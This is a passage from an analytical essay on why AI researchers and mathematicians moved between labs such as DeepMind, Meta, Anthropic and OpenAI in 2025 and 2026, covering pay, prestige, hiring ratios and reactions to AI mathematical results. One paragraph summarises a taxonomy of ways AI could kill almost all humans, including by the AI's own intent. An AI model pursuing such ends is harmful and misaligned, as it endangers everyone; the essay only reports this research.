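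DeepMind's employees also cited frustration at falling behind. In late 2025, Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. But Google then promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and had not released it by early August. Three engineers said the company had neglected coding while its rivals improved. One described working 60-hour weeks to catch up, and staff said morale had suffered.

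A stronger model can attract researchers because they admire it, want to use the methods and tools behind it, or expect its maker's shares to rise. The timing of departures could at least show whether the strength of the models matters. If it does, DeepMind's ratio should have improved after Gemini 3 and worsened during the delays that followed. Nolan gives only the first and last of Zeki's quarterly ratios, so the published figures don't show whether this happened.

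### Where the prestige went

Scientists can keep admiring and using a result without wanting to work for the company that produced it. AlphaFold has not lost its standing. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that the number of new papers building on it was still growing each month, while the numbers for comparable advances in structural biology had levelled off since 2024. Jin and colleagues similarly found that topics kept growing for ten years after a prize. But DeepMind became less attractive to researchers while AlphaFold research grew, despite the Nobel Prize.

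Researchers do seem to keep the credit for a breakthrough when they leave, as the signal explanation predicts. Silver could raise a billion dollars under a new company's name, and other labs competed for Shazeer years after the transformer paper. Well-known researchers can also bring less famous ones with them. Axios reported that one or two important hires can attract more, and that a major departure can set off others. Adler and Pritzel may have followed Jumper for this reason, though all three could also have responded separately to the same offer or reassignments.

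Prestige may also pass to whichever lab has the most impressive recent result. In 2026, Anthropic had stronger models than Google and was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, which fits this idea. But Anthropic also had shares that were about to be listed and a different policy on military work, so its popularity could have had several causes. Prestige doesn't easily explain why Meta attracted more of DeepMind's leavers than OpenAI did, since OpenAI had made the chatbot that changed the field.

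## The contest for researchers among AI companies since 2025

In June 2025 Meta began offering very large sums to recruit researchers from rival AI companies. It had plenty of money and computing power, but its latest language model, Llama 4, had received a lukewarm reception, and its rivals had produced the most celebrated recent results. Its hiring drive is therefore a rough test of how well a company can recruit with pay and computing power but little recent prestige.

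### Meta's offers

Pay was already high before Meta's hiring drive. Reuters reported that top OpenAI researchers regularly earned over $10 million a year, and that Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. By comparison, top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $542,000 in salary and shares. Companies paid AI researchers so much more because they believed a small group, between a few dozen and a thousand people, could determine whether a language model succeeded or failed.

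Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI systems, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its own chief AI officer. It was also rumoured to have offered researchers at OpenAI $100 million (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren accepted offers to leave OpenAI for Meta in late June 2025 (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*). On 30 June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a memo that the company's AI work would move into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost everything. The memo listed 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

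Zuckerberg offered recruits computing power as well as pay, arguing that Meta could build larger data centres than smaller labs could. Recruits may therefore have joined partly for the chips. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Meta's recruiting felt as if someone was "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began revising its own pay.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly turned down about $1 billion for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Meta also made offers above $1 billion to individual researchers who said no, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*, which does not name them or give their reasons. Money could still have motivated these refusals, since a researcher with shares in a fast-growing start-up might have expected to earn more by staying. Investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion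 in July 2025, and by November it was reportedly discussing a valuation of $50 billion.

Noam Brown's choice to join OpenAI in 2023 is easier to interpret because he took less money. Brown, who later worked on the company's advances in mathematical reasoning, told Reuters that OpenAI was "financially not the best option that I had". He chose it because it would put people and computing power behind the work he wanted to do, which a lab with no fame could also have offered.

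### What Meta got for its money

Early reports overstated departures among Meta's recruits. In August 2025, The Decoder (2025) relayed a report that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Meta's spokesman said in The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that Knight was the only active member of the division's core team to have left. Verma and another recruit, Rishabh Agarwal, had never started work there. More recruits left later, some for OpenAI.

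Meta also lost prestige it already had. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its research laboratory, FAIR, and its AI infrastructure teams. Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer and Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November after the company asked him to report to Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). LeCun raised $1 billion for a new company in Paris and recruited almost all of its founding team from Meta's researchers. They may have followed his reputation or shared his scientific views, but the job cuts had also given them a reason to leave.

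The new division has since released a series of models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. An image generator and an improved Muse Spark followed in July, but in August Meta was still paying Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year to use AI models through Microsoft's cloud service. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable model in October and ranked it first at acting as a personal or professional assistant. Later that week Meta released a version of Muse Spark that anyone could download, and in November it added a small, cheap model (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026).

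Money and computers were enough for Meta to assemble a working laboratory. They may have had to make up for a weaker reputation, but Meta was also in a hurry, and employers in a hurry pay more whatever their reputation. Its offers therefore don't show how much extra a company must pay because it lacks prestige.

### The SignalFire report

Anthropic was already hiring successfully before Meta's hiring drive. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to study job changes at AI labs in 2023 and 2024. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

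SignalFire also found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to rank them with any confidence, and Meta's figure covers its whole workforce, most of whom do not work on AI. Pay could explain some of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Technology companies normally hand over an employee's shares in stages over four years, so someone who leaves after two gives up part of the grant, and loses more if the shares are rising quickly.

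DeepMind's retention rate may be partly due to its contracts. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that the company was reportedly barring some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while still paying them. Some may have stayed because of the ban, and others may have kept DeepMind on their profiles while they waited to join a rival.

An eight-to-one ratio can arise even when nobody prefers either company. In a hypothetical example, one company has 3,000 engineers and another has 500, and a tenth of each group leaves every year. The larger company hires only to replace people who leave, while the smaller one is growing fast. Everyone who leaves has the same 1 in 3,000 chance of taking any particular opening at another employer.

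| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the start of the year | 3,000 | 500 |
| Engineers who leave | 300 | 50 |
| Engineers hired | 300 | 400 |
| Engineers at the end of the year | 3,000 | 850 |
| Leavers who join the other company | 40 | 5 |

The larger company loses 300 × 400/3,000 = 40 people to the smaller one, which loses 50 × 300/3,000 = 5 to the larger. The ratio is eight to one because the larger company has six times as many leavers and the smaller one has a third more openings. The flows are nearly equal as a share of staff, with 1.3% of the larger company's engineers moving to the smaller one and 1% moving the other way.

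The ratio depends on how many people each company hires in proportion to its staff, which here is 80% for the smaller company and 10% for the larger. If the smaller company had also hired only enough people to replace its 50 leavers, five would have moved in each direction despite the difference in size.

Growth probably explains only a little of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because OpenAI was growing quickly too. If the companies were equally appealing and a tenth of their staff left each year, Zeki's growth rates would produce a ratio of about 1.5 to one. For DeepMind, which was growing more slowly, the ratio would be 4.4 to one, a much larger part of the eleven to one that SignalFire reported. These estimates are rough because Zeki's figures are for later years. Popular companies also grow more easily, so correcting for growth may remove some of the appeal that the comparison is meant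 to measure.

SignalFire does not say whether it adjusted its ratios for size, but its comment that DeepMind's larger, longer-serving staff accounts for some of the gap suggests that it did not. The firm invests in AI start-ups and uses the same data to help them hire, so it gains from publicity for its findings. It credits Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of the Claude language model among developers, but did not test any of these explanations.

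In January 2026 SignalFire reported that candidates accept 95% of Anthropic's job offers. An acceptance rate is a better guide to a company's appeal than the ratio of moves between two companies, because it does not depend on how many people each employs. But a company can keep its rate high by making offers only to people who are likely to accept.

### Start-ups with famous founders

Two start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders had prestige before they had products. One was Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. Reuters reported that OpenAI offered a few researchers bonuses of $2 million and at least $20 million more in shares to keep them from joining him. His reputation was evidently strong enough to worry a much larger employer, though the researchers may also have hoped to get rich from the new company.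 In 2025 Meta hired away Safe Superintelligence's chief executive.

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her "own exploration", as Fortune (2025) reported. She hired 20 people from OpenAI before announcing Thinking Machines in February 2025. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined after briefly working at Anthropic. In July 2025 investors put $2 billion into the company, largely because of its team.

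After Murati rejected Meta's takeover offer, Meta approached her colleagues at Thinking Machines one at a time. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025 for a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years, or $250 million a year. That was more than 12 times the DeepMind offers Reuters had described a few months earlier, although some of it may have replaced shares he gave up. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Thinking Machines had reportedly dismissed Zoph, so his move did not simply reflect a preference for OpenAI.

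Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said being a co-founder was harming her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. Metz moved again in August, from OpenAI to Meta, and did not explain either move publicly.

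By April 2026, five members of Thinking Machines' original team had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI. All three companies had far more computing power, and those who left took their reputations with them. In July, Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling but acknowledged that it was not the best available, so those who stayed could not yet claim a breakthrough of their own.

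### Moves to and from Anthropic in 2026

Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's computer-vision work before starting an education company. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires most of its knowledge from huge amounts of data. He said he expected the next few years "at the frontier of LLMs" to be "especially formative" and wanted to return to research (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

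Karpathy's job at Anthropic continued work he had begun alone. In March he had left an AI agent to run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. It found 20 improvements, which cut a larger model's training time by 11%, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*. At Anthropic he was to start a team that used Claude in a similar way, with much greater resources. Anthropic also had a string of successful models and was reportedly discussing a valuation near $1 trillion, so its fame, its equipment and the value of its shares could each have attracted him. His announcement brought Anthropic publicity too, drawing nearly 3 million views within an hour.

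Admiration for a product played a clearer part in Thariq Shihipar's decision to join Anthropic. 钛媒体's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* describes an interview in which he recalled trying Claude Code, the company's programming tool, at a friend's urging in 2025. He said it astonished him and he immediately thought of working there. He may have wanted to help build the tool more than to share in its fame, but the tool itself drew him to the company.

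Shihipar left on 24 October 2026, a day after Anthony Morris, who had created Claude Code's desktop version. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, worked her last day on 30 October and then joined OpenAI. Business Insider reported her move and OpenAI confirmed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026). Wu said she respected OpenAI and mentioned that it had more than a billion users. Shihipar planned to take a break.

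All three praised Anthropic as they left, and none gave a specific reason for going. They worked on products and engineering, so their departures are weak evidence about researchers. The timing surprised people because Anthropic had just published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. But employees who leave before a listing can usually keep shares they have already earned, so they need not give up the gains.

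### The reasons movers gave

Others have explained their moves in more detail. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that many of the people he most trusted and respected had already gone to Anthropic, according to The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic*. Pulse 2.0 reported that Clive Chan, an early member of OpenAI's chip programme, told followers that Anthropic's talent, values and ambition had impressed him. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI in 2024 for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

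| Person | Move | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Brown | To OpenAI, 2023 | Staff and computers for his research | Resources |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI's neglect of safety | Aims |
| Max Schwarzer | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2026 | People he trusts and respects | Colleagues |
| Clive Chan | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2026 | Talent, values and ambition | Colleagues and aims |
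| Andrej Karpathy | To Anthropic, 2026 | Research at the frontier | Resources or standing |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines to OpenAI, 2026 | Health and a more focused job | None of these |
| Cat Wu | Anthropic to OpenAI, 2026 | Respect for OpenAI and its huge audience | Standing |

Nobody in the table gave pay as a reason, but that is unlikely to be true of the whole market. People who move for money have little reason to announce it, and those who received the largest offers mostly said nothing. Axios reported that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. Others feared that AI would soon do much of their work, and wanted to make money while their skills still earned unusually high pay. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried about recruits coming for the money instead of the mission.

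People may also find it awkward to admit that they want prestige. A recruiter told Axios that people moved partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world", and Wu's remark about a billion users could reflect a desire for either influence or recognition. Schwarzer's reason also overlaps with prestige, because a lab that employs many respected people is by definition respected. But he may have wanted to work with those particular people, and might have followed them to an unknown company.

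### Reputation for safety and the work people do

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was expanding its technology too quickly without enough safeguards. In 2025, Nolan listed Anthropic's commitment to safety among its attractions, along with its models and working conditions. Neither SignalFire nor Zeki has published separate figures for safety researchers, so the evidence on what recruits go on to do is limited to individual cases.

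People who already worked on safety have often kept working on it. Field reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of mental distress, had joined Anthropic's alignment team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a charitable funder, where he had studied the risks of powerful AI, to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it.

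Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 because of its safety mission, but worked mainly on making its models more capable. He began with reinforcement learning for models that operate a computer, then led the team that built internal research tools. He left after nearly two years and later published a letter to his former colleagues, summarised in 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). He was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

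According to Zarkesh, Anthropic's staff once seriously debated whether to do capabilities research at all, and the company then decided to keep up with the frontier without speeding it up. He said it had since come to treat self-improving AI as a goal worth pursuing. He thought that people who believe their company will handle AI better than its rivals come to see racing ahead as a good deed, which makes it hard to take any decision that might cause the company to fall behind. This is one former employee's view, but if he is right, a reputation for safety can increase the number of people doing capabilities research, because it attracts some who would have refused the same job at another lab.

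The same reputation can drive people away when they think the company has failed to live up to it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. That month, Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind to do independent safety research, according to *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026).

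Companies can also recruit safety specialists without being known for safety. In June 2026 Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security company Virtue AI, joined Meta's superintelligence division with some of their staff, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta did not disclose the terms. According to an internal memo, the company needed to keep increasingly capable agents safe as it released products to billions of people, so besides pay, the job offered them a chance for their work to reach many of those people.

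## Mathematicians who joined AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from solving contest problems for school students to proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. During the same period, several well-known mathematicians left universities for AI companies. The dates of the results and of many of the moves are known, and they show that some moves came too early for a particular result to have caused them.

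### The results and the moves

| When | Result | Move |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Several AI models solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal | |
| Late 2025 | | Ken Ono goes from the University of Virginia to Axiom Math, a start-up |
| Early 2026 | Models solve over half of ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof | Ernest Ryu takes leave from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to join OpenAI |
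| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Jacob Tsimerman announces that he is joining OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces solutions to ten open problems | |
| September 2026 | Mathematicians use AI models to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize | |
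| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude | |

Olympiad problems have known answers, so winning medals in 2025 was not research. But the medals persuaded many mathematicians to try the models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. The later results were new mathematics. One concerned the unit distance problem of how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, but OpenAI's model found a counterexample.

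Howlett (2026) wrote in *The summer AI ate math* that a few months earlier, any one of the summer's three biggest results would have been enough to get a young mathematician a tenure-track job. The Riemann proof was bigger still. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

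Ono and Ryu had moved before any of this, so the olympiad was the only headline result that could have influenced both of them. In early 2026, Quanta was already describing mathematicians leaving for OpenAI, Google and several start-ups, even though it judged that no single AI result was yet a world-beating breakthrough. The famous results did not start these departures, though they may have increased them.

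Ryu's own tests of the technology help explain why he joined OpenAI. He works on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the lowest or highest value of a function, and in the summer of 2025 he noticed that language models were getting much better at proofs. One evening in October, he gave ChatGPT a problem that had been open for 42 years and that he had tried to solve several times. It kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He kept the correct parts and fed them back, and he proved a simplified version in about 12 hours over three days. The full proof took a few more days. He joined OpenAI a few months after sharing the paper.

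Ryu's own experiment had convinced him to expect substantial discoveries from the next few models, so his move looks like a response to information rather than prestige. The company's fame or pay may also have attracted him. Taking a leave of absence was also less risky than giving up a professorship.

Alpöge's case suggests that hiring mathematicians can help produce breakthroughs. He already worked at Anthropic when he announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, four months before the Riemann proof. If companies that hire good mathematicians get better mathematical results, hiring and breakthroughs will rise together even if the breakthroughs don't impress any mathematicians.

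Companies also recruited professors in fields where AI had produced no comparable result. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists who study AI's effect on jobs, from Stanford and the universities of Chicago and Virginia. The companies wanted research that governments and businesses would read. Employers can therefore rush to hire star professors because of their own needs, and some of the mathematicians might have received offers even if AI had made no breakthrough in mathematics.

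### Jacob Tsimerman

Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal on 23 July 2026. The medal is awarded every four years to outstanding mathematicians under 40 and is often compared to a Nobel Prize. At the press conference after the ceremony, Tsimerman said he was joining OpenAI, where he would work on safety. Of the other three winners, one planned to continue with the same subject, one wanted to experiment with AI and one had no idea what to do next. Tsimerman is taking leave from Toronto, according to Cohen (2026) in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*.

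Tsimerman knew OpenAI's most celebrated mathematical result at first hand. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the AI's counterexample, which its nine authors had checked themselves, followed by reflections from each of them. Tsimerman was one of the nine, as was Daniel Litt, also of the University of Toronto. Litt has taken a more hopeful view than Tsimerman of what AI will mean for mathematicians. He imagined a library containing a proof of every theorem, with guides to explain them, and thought mathematicians would be thrilled to work in it.

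Tsimerman was already concerned about AI ten months before the unit distance disproof. In July 2025, the month of the olympiad results, he and Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, released the first version of *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, on how AI might lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sorted the possibilities by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. They offered a story for each, hoping that people who found the danger plausible would support measures to prevent it.

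In one of the stories, staff at robotics companies grow more loyal to their employers than to their governments. Those who disagree resign, and this selection effect makes the remaining staff more extreme as a group, even if nobody has changed their mind. A year before he chose to join a powerful company, Tsimerman had therefore thought about what can happen inside one when its critics leave.

Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reported that Tsimerman joined an AI company because he considers AI safety the most important issue of the time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine-learning lab. He wants mathematicians to study how groups of AI agents behave and to prove that they will not act in unintended ways. He told Quanta Magazine for *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that, given the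 stakes, "a very high level of assurance" is needed.

A second reason in the same profile is that Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because the career he would be training them for may not exist. He most enjoys solving a hard problem before anyone else, which will be difficult if AI always solves it first. He has also left a competition at the top before, when he got a perfect score at the olympiad at 16 and retired from contests, reasoning that he could only spoil his record.

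Money probably matters less in his case than in many others. As a graduate student he interned at Jane Street, a trading firm, and worked part-time for another investment company, then chose university research because he preferred longer and freer projects. But that was an early-career decision about finance, and it doesn't prove he would ignore a large offer from OpenAI at 38.

Tsimerman's career is also direct evidence that prestige can change what a researcher works on. For most of it, he worked on whatever interested him. About two years before the medal, he realised he had a chance of winning, gave up what he called fun side projects and concentrated on work the judges were likely to value. One result was a paper that required months of tedious calculation he had been avoiding. Jin and colleagues' study of scientific prizes measured how topics grew after an award, so it would have missed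 this effect, which comes before the award and influences people who never win.

His move to OpenAI supports the claim that breakthroughs draw researchers to AI companies. He helped verify OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and joined the company about two months after the disproof was announced. AI's rapid progress had already changed how he spent his time, and without it he might well have stayed in number theory.

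But he went to work on safety, whereas a simple account of prestige would predict that he would work on making AI more capable. He went because of a danger he had been writing about before OpenAI had any famous result in research mathematics. He seems to have seen a capability breakthrough as evidence that the danger was close. As AI got better at mathematics, safety research looked more urgent and staying in his old field made less sense.

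His stated reason explains why he joined a lab but not why he chose OpenAI, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers. OpenAI's recent success may have attracted him, he may have got to know people there while checking the disproof, or the offer itself may have persuaded him.

His work could also end up helping capabilities research. Mathematicians check proofs by computer, and AI companies use the same kind of checking to train models because it automatically identifies which of a model's answers are right. A better way to verify what an AI system does might therefore make it more capable as well as safer.

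Tsimerman is using his prestige to recruit people into AI safety. He told Understanding AI, for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was trying to direct people into the field "because I have some publicity on me now." OpenAI, the company he chose, also benefits from the publicity. People who follow his advice may apply there, and some may end up doing work other than safety.

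### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Most mathematicians who might change careers are not Fields medallists. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, conducted between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were students, and most worked in pure mathematics. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

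The survey asked respondents whether they had become more likely or less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Of the 266 people who answered, 69.9% (about 186) said less likely. The survey opened only days after the Navier–Stokes solution. Almost all the answers arrived before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions, and every answer arrived before the Riemann proof.

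The figure is a rough guide to the mood of young mathematicians. The organisers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked friends and colleagues to share the form in their departments, and it also spread through group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so the response rate can't be calculated. Those most worried about AI may also have been the most likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check and warn against treating it as rigorous data.

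The question also covers only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. Many young mathematicians leave universities in normal times, and people who expect to leave don't always do so.

Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written comments, including 29 about careers and the job market. Most of these were about funding, hiring and whether the work would still be worth doing. One person was considering a move into AI safety if the danger came to seem serious enough, and another wondered about studying something more applied. None mentioned wanting to join an AI company. This is only weak evidence against a strong pull from the labs, since the question didn't ask about employers, but if the pull were strong, some of the comments should have mentioned it.

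Several respondents worried that papers would no longer prove anything about the person who wrote them. One asked how hiring committees would know that a candidate was clever if an AI could reproduce the candidate's papers. In economic terms, AI is destroying a signal. Suppose that 20% of job candidates are outstanding. Before AI, 60% of the outstanding candidates and 10% of the others solve a hard problem during their doctorate. A candidate who has solved one then has a 60% chance of being outstanding:

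(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

Now suppose AI raises the two success rates to 90% and 80%. The same achievement then implies only a 22% chance, barely above the 20% the committee would have guessed without reading the application. These numbers are invented, but they show why the change hurts newcomers most, since professors who made their names before 2025 keep their reputations.

AI has also made it riskier to start a project. Respondents said they avoided well-known conjectures in case a model solved them first, and some had stopped talking openly about unfinished work. One respondent had published papers that were mostly write-ups of proofs an AI had found, and wrote that they were good for a CV but nothing to be proud of.

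Others were more cheerful. Some got more done with AI or understood papers faster, and one hoped it would end the pressure to publish constantly. One person who was optimistic about productivity was still pessimistic about the future, and expected AI to overtake human researchers within a year or so, even at choosing and framing problems.

### Attraction, access and fear

Mathematicians might join AI companies because they admire them, because they want to use models that outsiders cannot, or because they think their old careers are ending. A breakthrough strengthens all three motives, but only admiration is a response to prestige.

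The evidence for admiration is mixed because the results that impressed investors also angered many mathematicians. On the day of the Riemann proof, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human understood the proof and that companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity" for the superintelligence they want to build. One survey respondent disliked seeing labs train their models on problems the respondent had dreamed of solving. A breakthrough can evidently raise a company's standing with the public but lower it among specialists in the field.

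Access to unreleased models is a practical reason to join a lab, because companies often get their best results from them. The unit distance disproof and the ten solutions announced in August both came from internal OpenAI models. But well-known academics have used such systems without changing jobs. Terence Tao of UCLA and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University worked with Google DeepMind's staff on AlphaEvolve, which is not open to the public. Jordan Ellenberg of Wisconsin asked an acquaintance at DeepMind to run it on a problem overnight. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, worked with Alpöge on a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

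Young mathematicians have fewer such contacts. Of the 181 survey respondents who described how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves and 12% had free access from a lab. Unequal access to computing was among the concerns most widely shared by optimists and pessimists about AI. If mathematicians joined companies mainly for access, most of those who moved would probably lack connections, and moves would probably slow whenever a company released its best model. Ryu's case doesn't fit this explanation well, because he got his result by talking to ChatGPT. Ono's choice of a start-up over a frontier lab doesn't fit it easily either.

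Fear has the broadest support, because it appears in both Tsimerman's account and the survey. Mathematicians have left a subject before because someone was too good at it. In a 1994 essay, William Thurston described how he had quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, but had explained the ideas less successfully. The theorems made him famous, but other mathematicians abandoned the subject and its research community broke up. By contrast, the prizewinning topics that Jin and colleagues studied gained newcomers. The difference may depend on whether a breakthrough leaves other people something to work on.

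Many established mathematicians don't share the fear. The reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress where Tsimerman received his medal, and many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal the same day, expected people to supply new theories while AI filled in technical details. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that the models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academics. The proofs of September and November have made that argument much harder to defend. Deng's prediction is still compatible with AI solving famous problems, because it was about who would supply the ideas.

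Mathematicians' jobs also depend on whether universities and governments keep paying for them. Two people interviewed at the congress pointed to a White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If funders come to believe that machines can replace mathematicians, jobs may disappear before machines can do all of the work.

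Knowing where mathematicians go would help distinguish admiration from fear as a motive, since frightened people should spread across fields, with some going into finance, teaching or software. The famous moves can't settle this, because newspapers report on professors who join OpenAI but seldom on students who take jobs at banks.

### The Leiden Declaration

Some mathematicians have tried to set terms for working with AI companies through the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen mathematicians and colleagues in related fields drafted it after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. It came out on 2 June 2026, shortly after the unit distance disproof. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

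The drafters object to companies announcing results through press releases and blog posts, on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them. They think this exaggerates AI's role and hides the human work it builds on. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American that he worries about secrecy and gave AlphaProof as an example. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that the system had solved three difficult contest problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

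Their second objection is that companies may change which questions mathematicians ask. A company has good reason to favour problems that its system can solve and a computer can check. If jobs and grants go to work on those problems, researchers may choose problems because they suit AI systems, even when experts consider other problems deeper. Reviewers and employers in language research similarly rewarded people for using the latest model.

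The drafters also list high pay, computing resources and interesting work as reasons mathematicians accept company jobs. They do not list prestige. They point out that the offers have arrived while universities are short of money and academic posts are insecure. In their view, a researcher with a precarious job bargains with a rich company on unequal terms, even if both sides are willing.

They ask AI companies to let employees speak openly about corporate policies, but do not ask mathematicians to refuse jobs there. They ask mathematical organisations to provide legal help for members who work with industry, and they want publicly funded laboratories, independent of the companies, to study automated mathematics. These laboratories would let researchers use powerful tools without joining a company, although matching the companies' internal models would be expensive.

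Other mathematicians want closer ties with the labs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met in October. They recommended lasting partnerships with companies, guided by the mathematical community, with AI safety as one of the aims. They also called for universities to put students and early-career researchers first and to change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly. If departments gave more credit for explaining and organising mathematics, a young researcher would have less reason to leave when an AI solved her thesis problem.

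Young mathematicians are divided about statements of this kind. One survey respondent was tired of tenured professors writing about the value of understanding, which did nothing to ease the anxiety of people without permanent jobs. Another scorned a different declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and thought its signatories should have stayed up all night reading the Navier–Stokes proof. This respondent said the declaration had made many people in AI lose respect for the Fields Medal.

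## Safety research at the main machine-learning conferences

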